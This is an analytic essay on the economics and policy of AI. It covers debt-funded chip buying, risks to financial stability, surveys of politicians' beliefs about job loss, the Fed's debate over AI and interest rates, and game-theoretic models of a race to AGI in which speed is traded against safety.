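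Borrowers have to repay on schedule, so they need AI to be profitable soon as well as useful. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8% to buy chips, and repays it over five years at $2.5 billion a year. It expects to rent out the chips for $3.5 billion a year and spend $0.7 billion running them, which leaves $2.8 billion, enough to pay its lenders. If new competitors push rents down by 30%, only $1.75 billion is left, and the company defaults even though every chip is in use and customers are happy with the AI.

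Overestimating the value of being the sole seller can also make it seem worthwhile to release a model early. Suppose that skipping three months of safety tests would raise a company's chance of becoming the sole seller by 10 percentage points, and that accidents caused by the early release would cost the company $2 billion on average. If its managers value being the sole seller at $90 billion, skipping the tests seems to bring an expected gain of $9 billion for a cost of $2 billion. If rivals would soon catch up and the position is really worth $10 billion, the expected gain is only $1 billion, and the company should do the tests. A correct forecast would prevent a dangerous choice in this case. But if the position is worth $30 billion, the expected gain is $3 billion, and the company benefits from skipping the tests even with a correct forecast. The company's incentives are then the problem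 if most of the harm from an accident falls on other people.

Debt makes early release more tempting, because a company about to go bankrupt has little left to lose from an accident. Anthropic isn't about to go bankrupt. Mowshowitz reports that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But it has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing, roughly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If growth stalled, every month of delay would become harder to afford.

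The third danger is to the financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area has become more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice last year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. The commitments include leases and guarantees for separate companies that do the borrowing, so lenders can't easily tell how much a hyperscaler might owe.

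The financing is circular because hyperscalers invest in AI companies that then spend the money on the hyperscalers' computing. According to Graylin, gains on such investments made up nearly 60% of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026. If investors came to expect less revenue from AI, the AI companies would be worth less and could raise less money. The hyperscalers would then lose both investment gains and customers, just when they had to pay for the data centres they had ordered. The Bank adds that investors with heavy losses on shares might have to sell government bonds too. As with mortgages before 2008, people who had not invested in AI could also lose money.

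The Bank didn't predict a crisis. It judged the British financial system resilient, and recent swings in share prices had spread little to other markets. A crash might reduce some of the other risks from AI, because companies that can't raise money can't race as fast, though they might cut safety work first.

### Overpriced shares and underrated technology

A crash in AI shares wouldn't show that investors had been wrong about the technology. In the week before the Bank's report, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, and prices then partly recovered. AI systems didn't become less capable that week, but investors changed their minds about future profits or how much to pay for them.

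Cape Fear Advisors show that someone who buys Anthropic shares at a valuation of $2 trillion could earn less than US government bonds pay, even if Anthropic becomes one of the most successful companies in history. They assume that after next year, Anthropic's revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is $193 billion, the buyer earns between 11.4% and 13.9% a year over ten years. If it is $82 billion, the buyer earns between 2.2% and 4.5% a year, compared with roughly 5% from the bonds.

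After a crash, a government may mistake falling share prices for evidence that AI was overrated. That could be dangerous, because the government might then stop preparing for job losses or drop safety rules that it still needs. Cheap AI from many competing sellers would be bad for investors, but it could replace workers faster than expensive AI from a single seller.

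## What politicians and central bankers believe

If AI replaces many workers, politicians will decide how much help those workers get and how soon. Politicians are more likely to prepare for this if they expect it to happen. The most direct evidence of what they expect comes from Canada. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares surveys of 1,100 local politicians there and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought that AI would complement workers, while their constituents were more likely than they were to think it would replace them.

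Politicians also favoured long-term policy responses, while citizens preferred protection against short-term harm. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences in the groups' make-up.

### Sorting people by their pattern of answers

The researchers identified people's beliefs with latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers to several questions. Suppose a survey asks only whether AI will reduce hiring and whether it will lower wages, and the public consists of two groups of equal size. Among "substituters", 90% expect less hiring and 80% expect lower wages. Among "complementers", only 20% expect less hiring and 10% expect lower wages.

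If the two answers are independent within each group, 72% of substituters and 2% of complementers would say yes to both questions, so someone who does has a 97% chance of being a substituter. But 18% of each group would expect less hiring without lower wages, so a person who gives those answers is equally likely to belong to either. In a real study, researchers don't know the groups beforehand. They choose how many to look for, and a computer finds the group sizes and percentages that best fit everyone's answers.

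*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* applied this method to a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, lists the four types she and her colleagues found: complementers, substituters, sceptics who doubt that AI will have the promised effects, and people who are uncertain. Substituters were significantly more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Their support for limits on immigration may come from the lump-of-labour belief, since someone who thinks machines are using up a fixed number of jobs has a reason to keep other workers out. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that the types also tend to follow existing political divisions, which politicians could exploit.

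### Whether either group is mistaken

Neither the politicians nor the citizens are clearly wrong, because the same tool can complement some workers and replace others. Executives told central banks to expect small job losses, which is closer to the politicians' view. The payroll study found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 16% below trend, which supports the citizens' fears, at least for that group.

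The two groups may also be thinking about different people. Suppose AI raises the pay of 95 workers in a town by $1,000 each and costs the other five $10,000 each. The town gains $45,000 overall, so a mayor is right that AI benefits the town as a whole, but the five who lose money are also right to want protection. If nobody knows in advance who the five will be, all 100 may sensibly want insurance, even though the average gain is $450 per worker.

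Politicians are more likely to be wrong about timing. Policies that take ten years to work are enough only if workers lose their jobs slowly. Even a politician who is right that AI will eventually complement most workers could leave many of them without help in the meantime.

The Canadian study found an exception in communities highly exposed to earlier automation, where politicians were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits. They may have learned from what happened to their towns, or they may be repeating what their voters think. They could also be wrong to expect AI to affect offices the way robots affected factories. If they did learn from experience, politicians elsewhere may not become cautious until their own towns have lost jobs, when it is too late to prepare.

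### Local officials in the United States

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships, conducted between April 2022 and June 2023. The first had 524 respondents, and the second, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, had 504. The officials were pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs and divided about its effect on the national economy.

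| Expected effect of AI, 2025–50 | Increase | Decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in their community | 17% | 48% |
| Incomes in their community | 22% | 41% |
| Inequality in their community | 38% | 10% |
| Size of the US economy | 38% | 24% |

These officials seem gloomier than the Canadian politicians, but the surveys asked different questions. Someone can think AI will make the remaining workers more valuable and still expect fewer jobs.

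Most respondents (76%) called retraining beneficial, while only 24% supported a universal basic income and 58% opposed one. These preferences make sense if jobs move from one occupation to another. An official who expects a large and permanent fall in the number of jobs should be less confident in retraining, because there would be too few vacancies for the retrained workers.

Democratic and Republican officials expected similar effects from AI, but in 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted regulation. Correcting officials' economic beliefs would probably not remove this difference, which suggests that a better economic model might not change a politician's choice. Over time, however, the share of officials who thought AI's effects up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and overall support for regulation rose with it, from 56% to 74%. ChatGPT's release may have caused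 both increases.

Many officials had no firm economic beliefs to correct. When asked about the US economy, 22% answered "don't know". On AI, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions, while 30% felt well enough informed. These officials may adopt the beliefs of whoever briefs them first.

All this is weak evidence about politicians in general. Both surveys cover local officials, who don't set national unemployment benefits or safety rules for AI companies, and the American answers are more than three years old. National legislators reveal their views mainly in speeches, where they have a reason to please voters. Even for the American public, no dataset tracks beliefs about AI's economic effects over time, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. The foundation is funding four surveys by Magistro over 18 months to fill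 that gap.

### Warsh's case for lower interest rates

Central bankers explain their reasoning in far more detail than most politicians do. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, aims for full employment and inflation of 2%. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, which slows the rise in prices.

In January 2026 President Donald Trump, who wanted much lower interest rates, chose Kevin Warsh as the Fed's next chairman. Warsh had written that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force" (Kedia, 2026, *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*) and had claimed that this would let the Fed cut rates. The argument is that AI slows the growth of labour costs. If wages rise by 4% a year and output per hour by 1.5%, the labour cost of each product rises by about 2.5%. If AI lifts the growth of output per hour to 3%, that cost rises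 by only about 1%. Competition then holds down prices, and the Fed can control inflation with lower rates. Kitco's *Fed's Goolsbee* (2026) reports that Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, also thought the productivity gains were solid enough to justify lower rates.

Warsh's critics doubt that productivity gains will come soon enough, and that the gains would lead to lower interest rates if they did. Few of them dispute that higher productivity lowers costs.

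### Why faster growth can raise interest rates

The main objection concerns the neutral interest rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. A standard formula is

neutral rate = impatience + (a constant × growth)

Impatience is the return people would want for postponing spending even if they expected their incomes to stay the same. The constant measures how strongly they want to spread their spending evenly over their lives. People who expect to be richer later want to spend some of that money now, so they save less and borrow more. Interest rates have to rise to keep their spending within what the economy can already produce. If growth rises from 2% to 3%, the neutral rate rises by one percentage point with a constant of 1, or half a point with a constant of 0.5. The formula leaves out other influences, such as government borrowing and an ageing population,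 so it is better for estimating changes in the neutral rate than its level.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, made this objection in February. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), he added that firms would also borrow more to invest in AI. He had already raised his estimate of the neutral rate slightly because of higher productivity, and he concluded that "the AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, had made a similar argument that month, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026).

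Warsh's conclusion could survive this objection, because the rate the Fed sets also depends on inflation. Roubini (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is in for a Rude Awakening*, accepts that AI could lower that rate while raising the neutral one. A simple version of the Taylor rule, a formula that economists use as a rough guide to policy, shows how. When unemployment is at its normal level,

policy rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%)

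Suppose the neutral rate starts at 1% and inflation at 3%.

| Situation | Neutral rate | Inflation | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI has any effect | 1% | 3% | 4.5% |
| AI lowers inflation only | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| AI lowers inflation and raises the neutral rate | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In the last row, the Fed can cut its rate by half a point, as Warsh would predict. But without AI, the Fed would eventually have brought inflation down to 2%, and its rate would then have been 3%. AI could therefore allow lower rates than today's and still leave them higher than they would have been without it. Much of the dispute arises because some people compare rates under AI with today's rates, while others compare them with what rates would have been without AI.

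Which of the second and third rows is more realistic depends on whether people expect the productivity boom. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago simulated both cases. When households expect faster growth, they try to spend more before it arrives, which raises the neutral rate. When the boom surprises them, they have no reason to spend early, so the neutral rate doesn't change. Lower costs then reduce inflation, and the Fed can cut interest rates.

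So Warsh's argument works best for a boom that few people expect, but an AI boom is already widely expected. Business leaders take it for granted more widely than they did the technology boom of the 1990s, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), and investment and share prices reflect that expectation. Most executives in the central banks' surveys expected only modest gains at their own firms, which supports Warsh's argument a little. But the companies building data centres expect much larger gains, and they are the ones borrowing.

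Barr also pointed out that AI may only replace the fading benefits of earlier inventions. Growth would then stay near its usual pace, and AI would give the Fed little reason to raise or lower interest rates.

### Data centres raise demand first

Even if AI eventually lowers prices, building it can raise them. Suppose an economy at full capacity produces $100 billion of goods and services a month, and AI companies start spending an extra $1 billion a month on data centres. Unless other people spend $1 billion less, buyers compete for the same workers and materials, and prices rise. The data centres may later help the economy produce far more. But if the Fed cuts rates now because it expects those gains, it adds to demand while the economy is still at full capacity.

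In November several Fed policymakers said they were worried about this effect. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that data centres had sharply raised demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper, and that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. But higher prices for a few products don't prove that AI is driving overall inflation. Barr blamed tariffs for much of the rise in goods prices last year, and the conflict in the Middle East has since pushed up the price of fuel. High inflation in 2026 therefore doesn't refute Warsh's claim about AI's long-run effects.

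### The 1990s precedent

Warsh's best evidence is the Fed's decision under Alan Greenspan not to raise rates in September 1996, which Wiseman (2026) describes in *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*. Wages were rising, and other policymakers wanted to raise rates before prices followed. Official statistics showed no surge in productivity, but companies were telling the Fed how much they had gained from computers. Greenspan had staff go through decades of data, which implied that service firms had become less productive despite fierce competition and heavy investment in technology. He didn't believe it, and he persuaded his colleagues to wait.

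The economy then grew by more than 4% in each year from 1997 to 2000. Inflation stayed below 2% for 17 straight months, and unemployment fell to 3.8%. A central bank that had waited for proof in the statistics would have slowed a boom that was not causing inflation. A column in the Washington Examiner, *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026), similarly defends Warsh by suggesting that AI may be allowing the economy to grow faster without inflation.

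In a speech published by the Chicago Fed (2025), its president, Austan Goolsbee, called higher productivity "the positive supply-shock of our dreams". But he argued that Greenspan only delayed raising rates, and never proposed cutting them because productivity was growing. Inflation was also low in 1996, whereas it has now been above target for years. From the middle of 1999 the Fed did tighten policy, and within a year its main rate had gone up by 1.75 percentage points, to 6.5%.

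Other conditions have also changed since the 1990s, when countries were lowering tariffs, immigration was increasing, and the US government was moving into surplus. Today tariffs are higher, immigration is restricted, and the government borrows heavily. The precedent is a good reason not to raise rates merely because growth is strong, but a poor reason to cut them when inflation is well above target.

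### Raising rates during an AI boom

Warsh was more cautious by the time of his Senate confirmation hearing. He said AI could be the "most productivity enhancing wave of our lifetimes", but that the Fed needed better data and shouldn't bet on gains that might not come, according to Asianet Newsable's *Warsh eyes AI as productivity boon, urges Fed policy caution*.

Warsh took over at the Fed in May. His August speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), treated much of the economics of AI as unsettled, including whether AI would complement workers or compete with them, when productivity would rise and who would keep the profits. He estimated that AI accounted for more than half of this year's growth in business investment. He said that with inflation at 3.7%, the Fed should focus mainly on prices.

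In September the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point, the first increase since 2023. At a conference in Bangkok in October, Warsh said that AI investment was clearly adding to demand before it added to supply (ABC News, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*, 2026), as his critics had been arguing.

The Fed last raised rates in September and will probably raise them again soon. Reuters' *Fed rate hike seen next week, with two on tap in 2027* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that traders expect another quarter-point increase at the meeting on 8–9 December, to a range of 4.00–4.25%. Inflation was 3.8% in October, or 3.3% without its most volatile components. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, which led traders to expect two further increases in 2027 instead of three. A fall in AI-related share prices has added to doubts about how far rates can rise.

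Warsh could have raised rates in September without changing his mind about AI. If the neutral rate is 1%, underlying inflation of 3.3% implies a policy rate of 4.95% under the Taylor rule. If AI has raised the neutral rate to 2%, the rule gives 5.95%. Both figures are well above the present range of 3.75–4.00%, so someone with either economic model could have supported the increase. It therefore doesn't show that Warsh argued for lower rates to get the job and then dropped the argument, though he had an incentive to do so because Trump wanted cuts. Whether AI has raised the neutral rate will matter much more when inflation is near 2% and the two models imply rates of 3% and 4%.

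Warsh also has only one of the twelve votes on rates. Kedia predicted in May that the other members would limit the influence of Warsh's views, as they had limited Miran's. Miran had dissented in favour of lower rates at every meeting since joining the Fed the previous September, but the other members never followed him.

### The task force and its scenarios

Soon after taking office, Warsh set up a task force to study AI's effects on productivity and jobs. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists its leaders as Marc Andreessen, a founder of a16z; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, an executive at Microsoft. All three know the technology well and work for organisations that fund, build or sell it. Such companies would gain from lower interest rates, so they have a reason to favour Warsh's original argument. But exaggerating AI's effect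 on growth could leave them facing higher rates, because faster growth raises rates in Barr's model.

Warsh told Congress that the Fed was "not outsourcing anything" and would make the decisions itself, FedScoop reports. In August he had said the task force's recommendations would have "no bearing" on current rate decisions. At its conference in San Francisco on 16 November, technology executives described major productivity gains, and Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic impact (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*).

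Warsh opened the conference with three scenarios, which he presented as illustrations, not forecasts. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes the first two in detail. The last column below comes from applying the arguments already described, not from Warsh.

| Scenario | Growth | Unemployment | Likely effect on interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
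| Workers and owners share a boom | Persistently above average | Low | Higher than without AI |
| AI displaces many workers | Above average | Higher than at normal full employment | Unclear |
| AI investments disappoint and shares fall | Slows | Rises | Lower |

The Fed's staff are also planning for attacks on critical infrastructure by people using AI, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026). Warsh didn't discuss inflation at the conference, although many of his colleagues blamed data centres for part of it. He had acknowledged the effect on demand a month earlier, so the omission is only weak evidence that he rejects their view. Three days before the conference, Jefferson again argued that AI could raise interest rates over time even if inflation fell.

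Planning for several outcomes is clearly better than relying on one forecast. Barr's February speech had described similar scenarios: gradual adoption, a "jobless boom" and stalled progress. He thought the evidence so far fitted gradual adoption best. In a March speech published by the Philadelphia Fed (2026), another official set out three scenarios and asked whether policymakers fully appreciated how widely the outcomes could differ.

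Barr warned that policymakers could find it difficult to tell the second scenario from the third while it was happening, and this would be the Fed's hardest problem. Unemployment rises in both. In an ordinary slump, lower rates encourage spending and firms rehire. If AI now does the work, lower rates can replace some of the spending that displaced workers have cut, but they don't give employers a reason to rehire those workers for the same tasks. A Fed that mistook displacement for a slump could cut rates too far and cause inflation, while the opposite mistake might leave people unemployed whom lower rates could have helped.

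Officials' beliefs about AI would affect their decisions. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor and self-described techno-optimist, regards capital and labour as complements, according to Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026). An official with that view might be quicker to interpret rising unemployment as a sign of a slump and call for lower interest rates.

### What a mistake about rates would cost

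Kedia calls Warsh's original argument a forecast "dressed as a framework", because it relies on one estimate of AI's effect on productivity when the estimates differ about tenfold. He wants the Fed to publish a formula that ties its interest rate to inflation and employment. If AI lowers inflation, the formula would lower the rate without anyone having to predict what AI companies will achieve.

A formula would reduce the Fed's dependence on forecasts but wouldn't remove it, because a rule like Taylor's needs an estimate of the neutral rate. Suppose AI raises the neutral rate to 2% and the Fed keeps using 1%. The economy is stable only when the inflation-adjusted rate reaches 2%. The rule raises that rate by half a point for each point of inflation above the 2% target, so inflation would settle at 4% until the Fed revised its estimate.

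Rates that are too low would also encourage the fragile borrowing described earlier, though perhaps less than one might expect. The company that borrowed $10 billion to buy chips would pay about $65 million a year less at 7% interest than at 8%, while the 30% fall in rents cost it more than $1 billion a year. Lenders' mistakes about AI's revenue therefore make such debts more dangerous than a central bank's one-point mistake on rates does. Rates matter more for power stations and other assets that take decades to pay off. Cutting the rate from 8% to 7% lowers the yearly payments on a 30-year loan by about 9%.

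The Fed could also make the opposite mistake. If AI has already increased what the economy can produce and officials treat strong growth as a sign of overheating, they will raise interest rates too far and put people out of work for no benefit. Greenspan avoided this mistake in 1996.

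## The belief that the first to reach advanced AI wins a decisive economic prize

A central bank that misjudges AI can correct its interest rate at the next meeting. A government that expects a large first-mover prize has a reason not to wait for evidence, because a rival might reach very capable AI in the meantime. The belief can therefore justify risks that few people would accept for an ordinary technology. It rests on four premises:

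1. A lead in AI brings large economic gains.
2. The lead lasts.
3. Rivals can't copy what the leader has done.
4. Care costs the lead, because a developer that spends time on safety falls behind.

Someone can accept the first premise and doubt the rest. A country's gain from AI also differs from the profits of its AI companies, since the country benefits when its firms get cheap AI from any supplier. Airbnb runs customer service on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. The fourth premise can also be false, because a developer that hurries may cause an accident, and the public reaction may delay it longer than the safety work would have.

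### How the idea reached US policy

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes what followed. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

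In its strongest form, the belief is that AGI will come soon and suddenly, and that whoever builds it first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage". These ideas spread in Washington after the release of ChatGPT, as some of Biden's senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI.

The Trump administration still described AI as a race but defined winning differently. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". That amounts to a large market share, and it implies the opposite policy on chips from a race to AGI. Selling advanced chips to China is dangerous if AGI decides everything, but if winning depends on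 market share, refusing to sell them hands customers to Chinese chipmakers.

Companies used the race to argue for policies they wanted. a16z paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. In 2017 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such statements are poor evidence of what executives believe, but they may have influenced officials' beliefs. Transformer is itself connected to this policy debate, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the organisations that Transformer says influenced Biden's policy.

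On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That week Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

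China's government probably isn't running the same race. Transformer points out that its main AI strategy, which aims to spread AI through existing industries, doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. A government with a secret AGI programme would also leave it out of published plans, so better evidence is that China hasn't concentrated its computing power in one place, as a serious state programme would probably require. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but their companies spend far less than American rivals.

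China isn't clearly ahead in the race to adopt AI either. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But it also cites Microsoft figures from 2025 in which 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. China had more than five times as many factory robots as the United States.

If American officials are wrong about China's aims, they could start the race they fear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the gains from racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race. There is at least anecdotal support for the second claim. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the Action Plan's opening line had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

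### How the size of the prize decides the choice

Suppose that racing raises an actor's chance of winning by 20 percentage points but also raises the chance of a disaster by 5 points, and that the actor would lose 300 in a disaster. The expected loss from racing is 5% of 300, or 15, so the actor races only if the prize is worth more than 75. A prize of 100 gives an expected gain of 20, which is enough to make the actor race, while a prize of 50 gives only 10.

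An actor who believes the prize is 100 when it is really 50 therefore races by mistake, and a better forecast would prevent this. But suppose the disaster would cost everyone 300 in total, and the actor would bear only 100 of that. The actor's expected cost is then 5, so it races for any prize above 25, and correcting its estimate from 100 to 50 changes nothing. *The Suicide Region* (2025), which models the race as a series of investment options, concludes that the race stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much liability this would take. However, liability is limited because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

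The risk of disaster matters as much as the size of the prize. If racing raised the chance of disaster by 7 percentage points instead of 5, the expected loss would be 21, and even a prize of 100 wouldn't justify it. This may be why officials who doubt that AGI is near can still oppose safety rules. They expect a smaller prize, but probably also see less danger.

### When a lead grows by itself

Whether the prize is closer to 50 or to 100 depends largely on whether a lead grows or fades. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, models this with two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their computing hardware, and in some versions also in other capital.

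These gaps widen each other. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware and so allows still wider use. But the follower also copies the leader's technology, and the leader runs out of new places to use it.

A simplified version with two gaps shows how this can go either way. Suppose the leader is equally far ahead in the quality of its AI and in how widely it uses AI, and that each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own. If each gap also adds 10% a year to the other, both shrink by 10% a year and the follower catches up. If each adds 30%, both grow by 10% a year, although the follower copies as fast as before. In general, with each rate written as a positive number, the lead grows if

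effect of quality on use × effect of use on quality > rate at which the quality gap shrinks × rate at which the use gap shrinks

The left side is 0.01 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, while the right side is 0.04 in both. Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage when these loops outweigh the forces that would close it. The quality gap may also widen in a simpler way, without wider use, if the leader's AI does AI research. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

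Nobody knows the real values of these rates, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to higher productivity. Each simulation covered 20 years.

| Head start and speed of investment | Gap tends to close | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
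|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start hardly changed whether the gap closed, but it made extreme gaps much more common. In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself evenly from between −0.30 and +0.50 a year, so about five in eight simulations assumed an intelligence explosion, in which the lead widens by itself. Roughly 78% of those simulations reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others, and they made up 96% of all the simulations that reached one. Someone who gives a self-widening lead a 10%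 chance, and accepts all the other ranges, should put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, instead of the 51% across all simulations.

The top of that range also depends on only the leader automating AI research. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes a self-reinforcing lead more plausible, but the lead widens only if rivals' AI speeds up their research less. For a hundredfold gap after 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected total growth of about 3.5% a year even if AI surpassed people at most tasks.

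The main model also assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly, although Sytsma shows that a lead can still become decisive without this. Another assumption is that the follower's ability to catch up doesn't improve as the gap grows. If it did, some of the runaway gaps would level off, perhaps at a very high level. Most important for the decision to race, the model leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control, so it can help estimate the prize of 50 or 100 in the earlier example but not the expected cost of 15.

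Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Strongly restricting the leader's hardware and technology prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier worked better. Sytsma recommends neither racing nor agreeing on limits. The results could support racing, since a country that falls behind may not recover, but they equally support agreeing on limits while the gap is small.

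The first to reach advanced AI may win a decisive economic prize if its AI improves itself and its rivals' AI can't, or if it can use its income from AI to buy hardware faster than rivals can catch up. The evidence doesn't justify officials in treating this outcome as certain, or in dismissing it because earlier technologies spread.

### What two countries would choose

The example of the lone actor left out the rival's response. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, analyse a game between two countries such as the United States and China. Each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c from the added risk of catastrophe. When only one accelerates, the careful one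 still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Everything turns on whether

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the prize, meaning the difference between coming first and second. With x at 0.3 and c at 15, the numbers match the earlier example, since racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%. If coming second is worth 20, one country's expected results are:

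| What the countries do | Prize of 100 | Prize of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 70 | 45 |
| Only this country races | 75 | 40 |
| Only the rival races | 35 | 20 |
| Both race | 55 | 30 |

With a prize of 100, a country does better by racing whether its rival is careful (75 instead of 70) or races (55 instead of 35). Both countries therefore race and get 55 each, although each would have got 70 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a prize of 50, each country does best by doing what its rival does. This is a coordination game, in which both being careful and both racing are stable outcomes.

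A more modest view of the prize therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the right-hand column, a country should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be careful too. Two governments that both know the prize is small could still race because each suspects the other. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress ways for countries to verify what their rivals are doing.

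This conclusion depends on their assumption that a second racer adds no further risk. Suppose it added another 15 to the expected cost. With a prize of 50, a country whose rival was racing would get 15 by joining in and 20 by staying careful. It would therefore be careful whatever its rival did, and a correct estimate of the prize would be enough to prevent the race. With a prize of 100, it would still race. Abraham and colleagues mention the possibility of added risk among the limits of their model, along with the chance that coming second is better because a follower can learn from the leader's work.

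In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, each country can punish the other for racing by racing later, and this threat can keep both careful. The threat works only if, until AGI is built, both countries are better off when both are careful than when both race, and if they can detect cheating. A government that wrongly thinks AGI is a few months away may therefore abandon an agreement that would have held for years.

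### Racing for a prize with negative value

Competing companies can race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

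An invented example shows why. Ten firms have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost every firm 100, including any that had left the race. Each firm can expect to win 10 and lose 20, for a net result of −10. If one firm leaves, the chance of disaster falls only to 19%, so that firm can expect −19 and does better by staying in. All ten would be better off if they all stopped, and they know it. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026): "Because other firms are racing."

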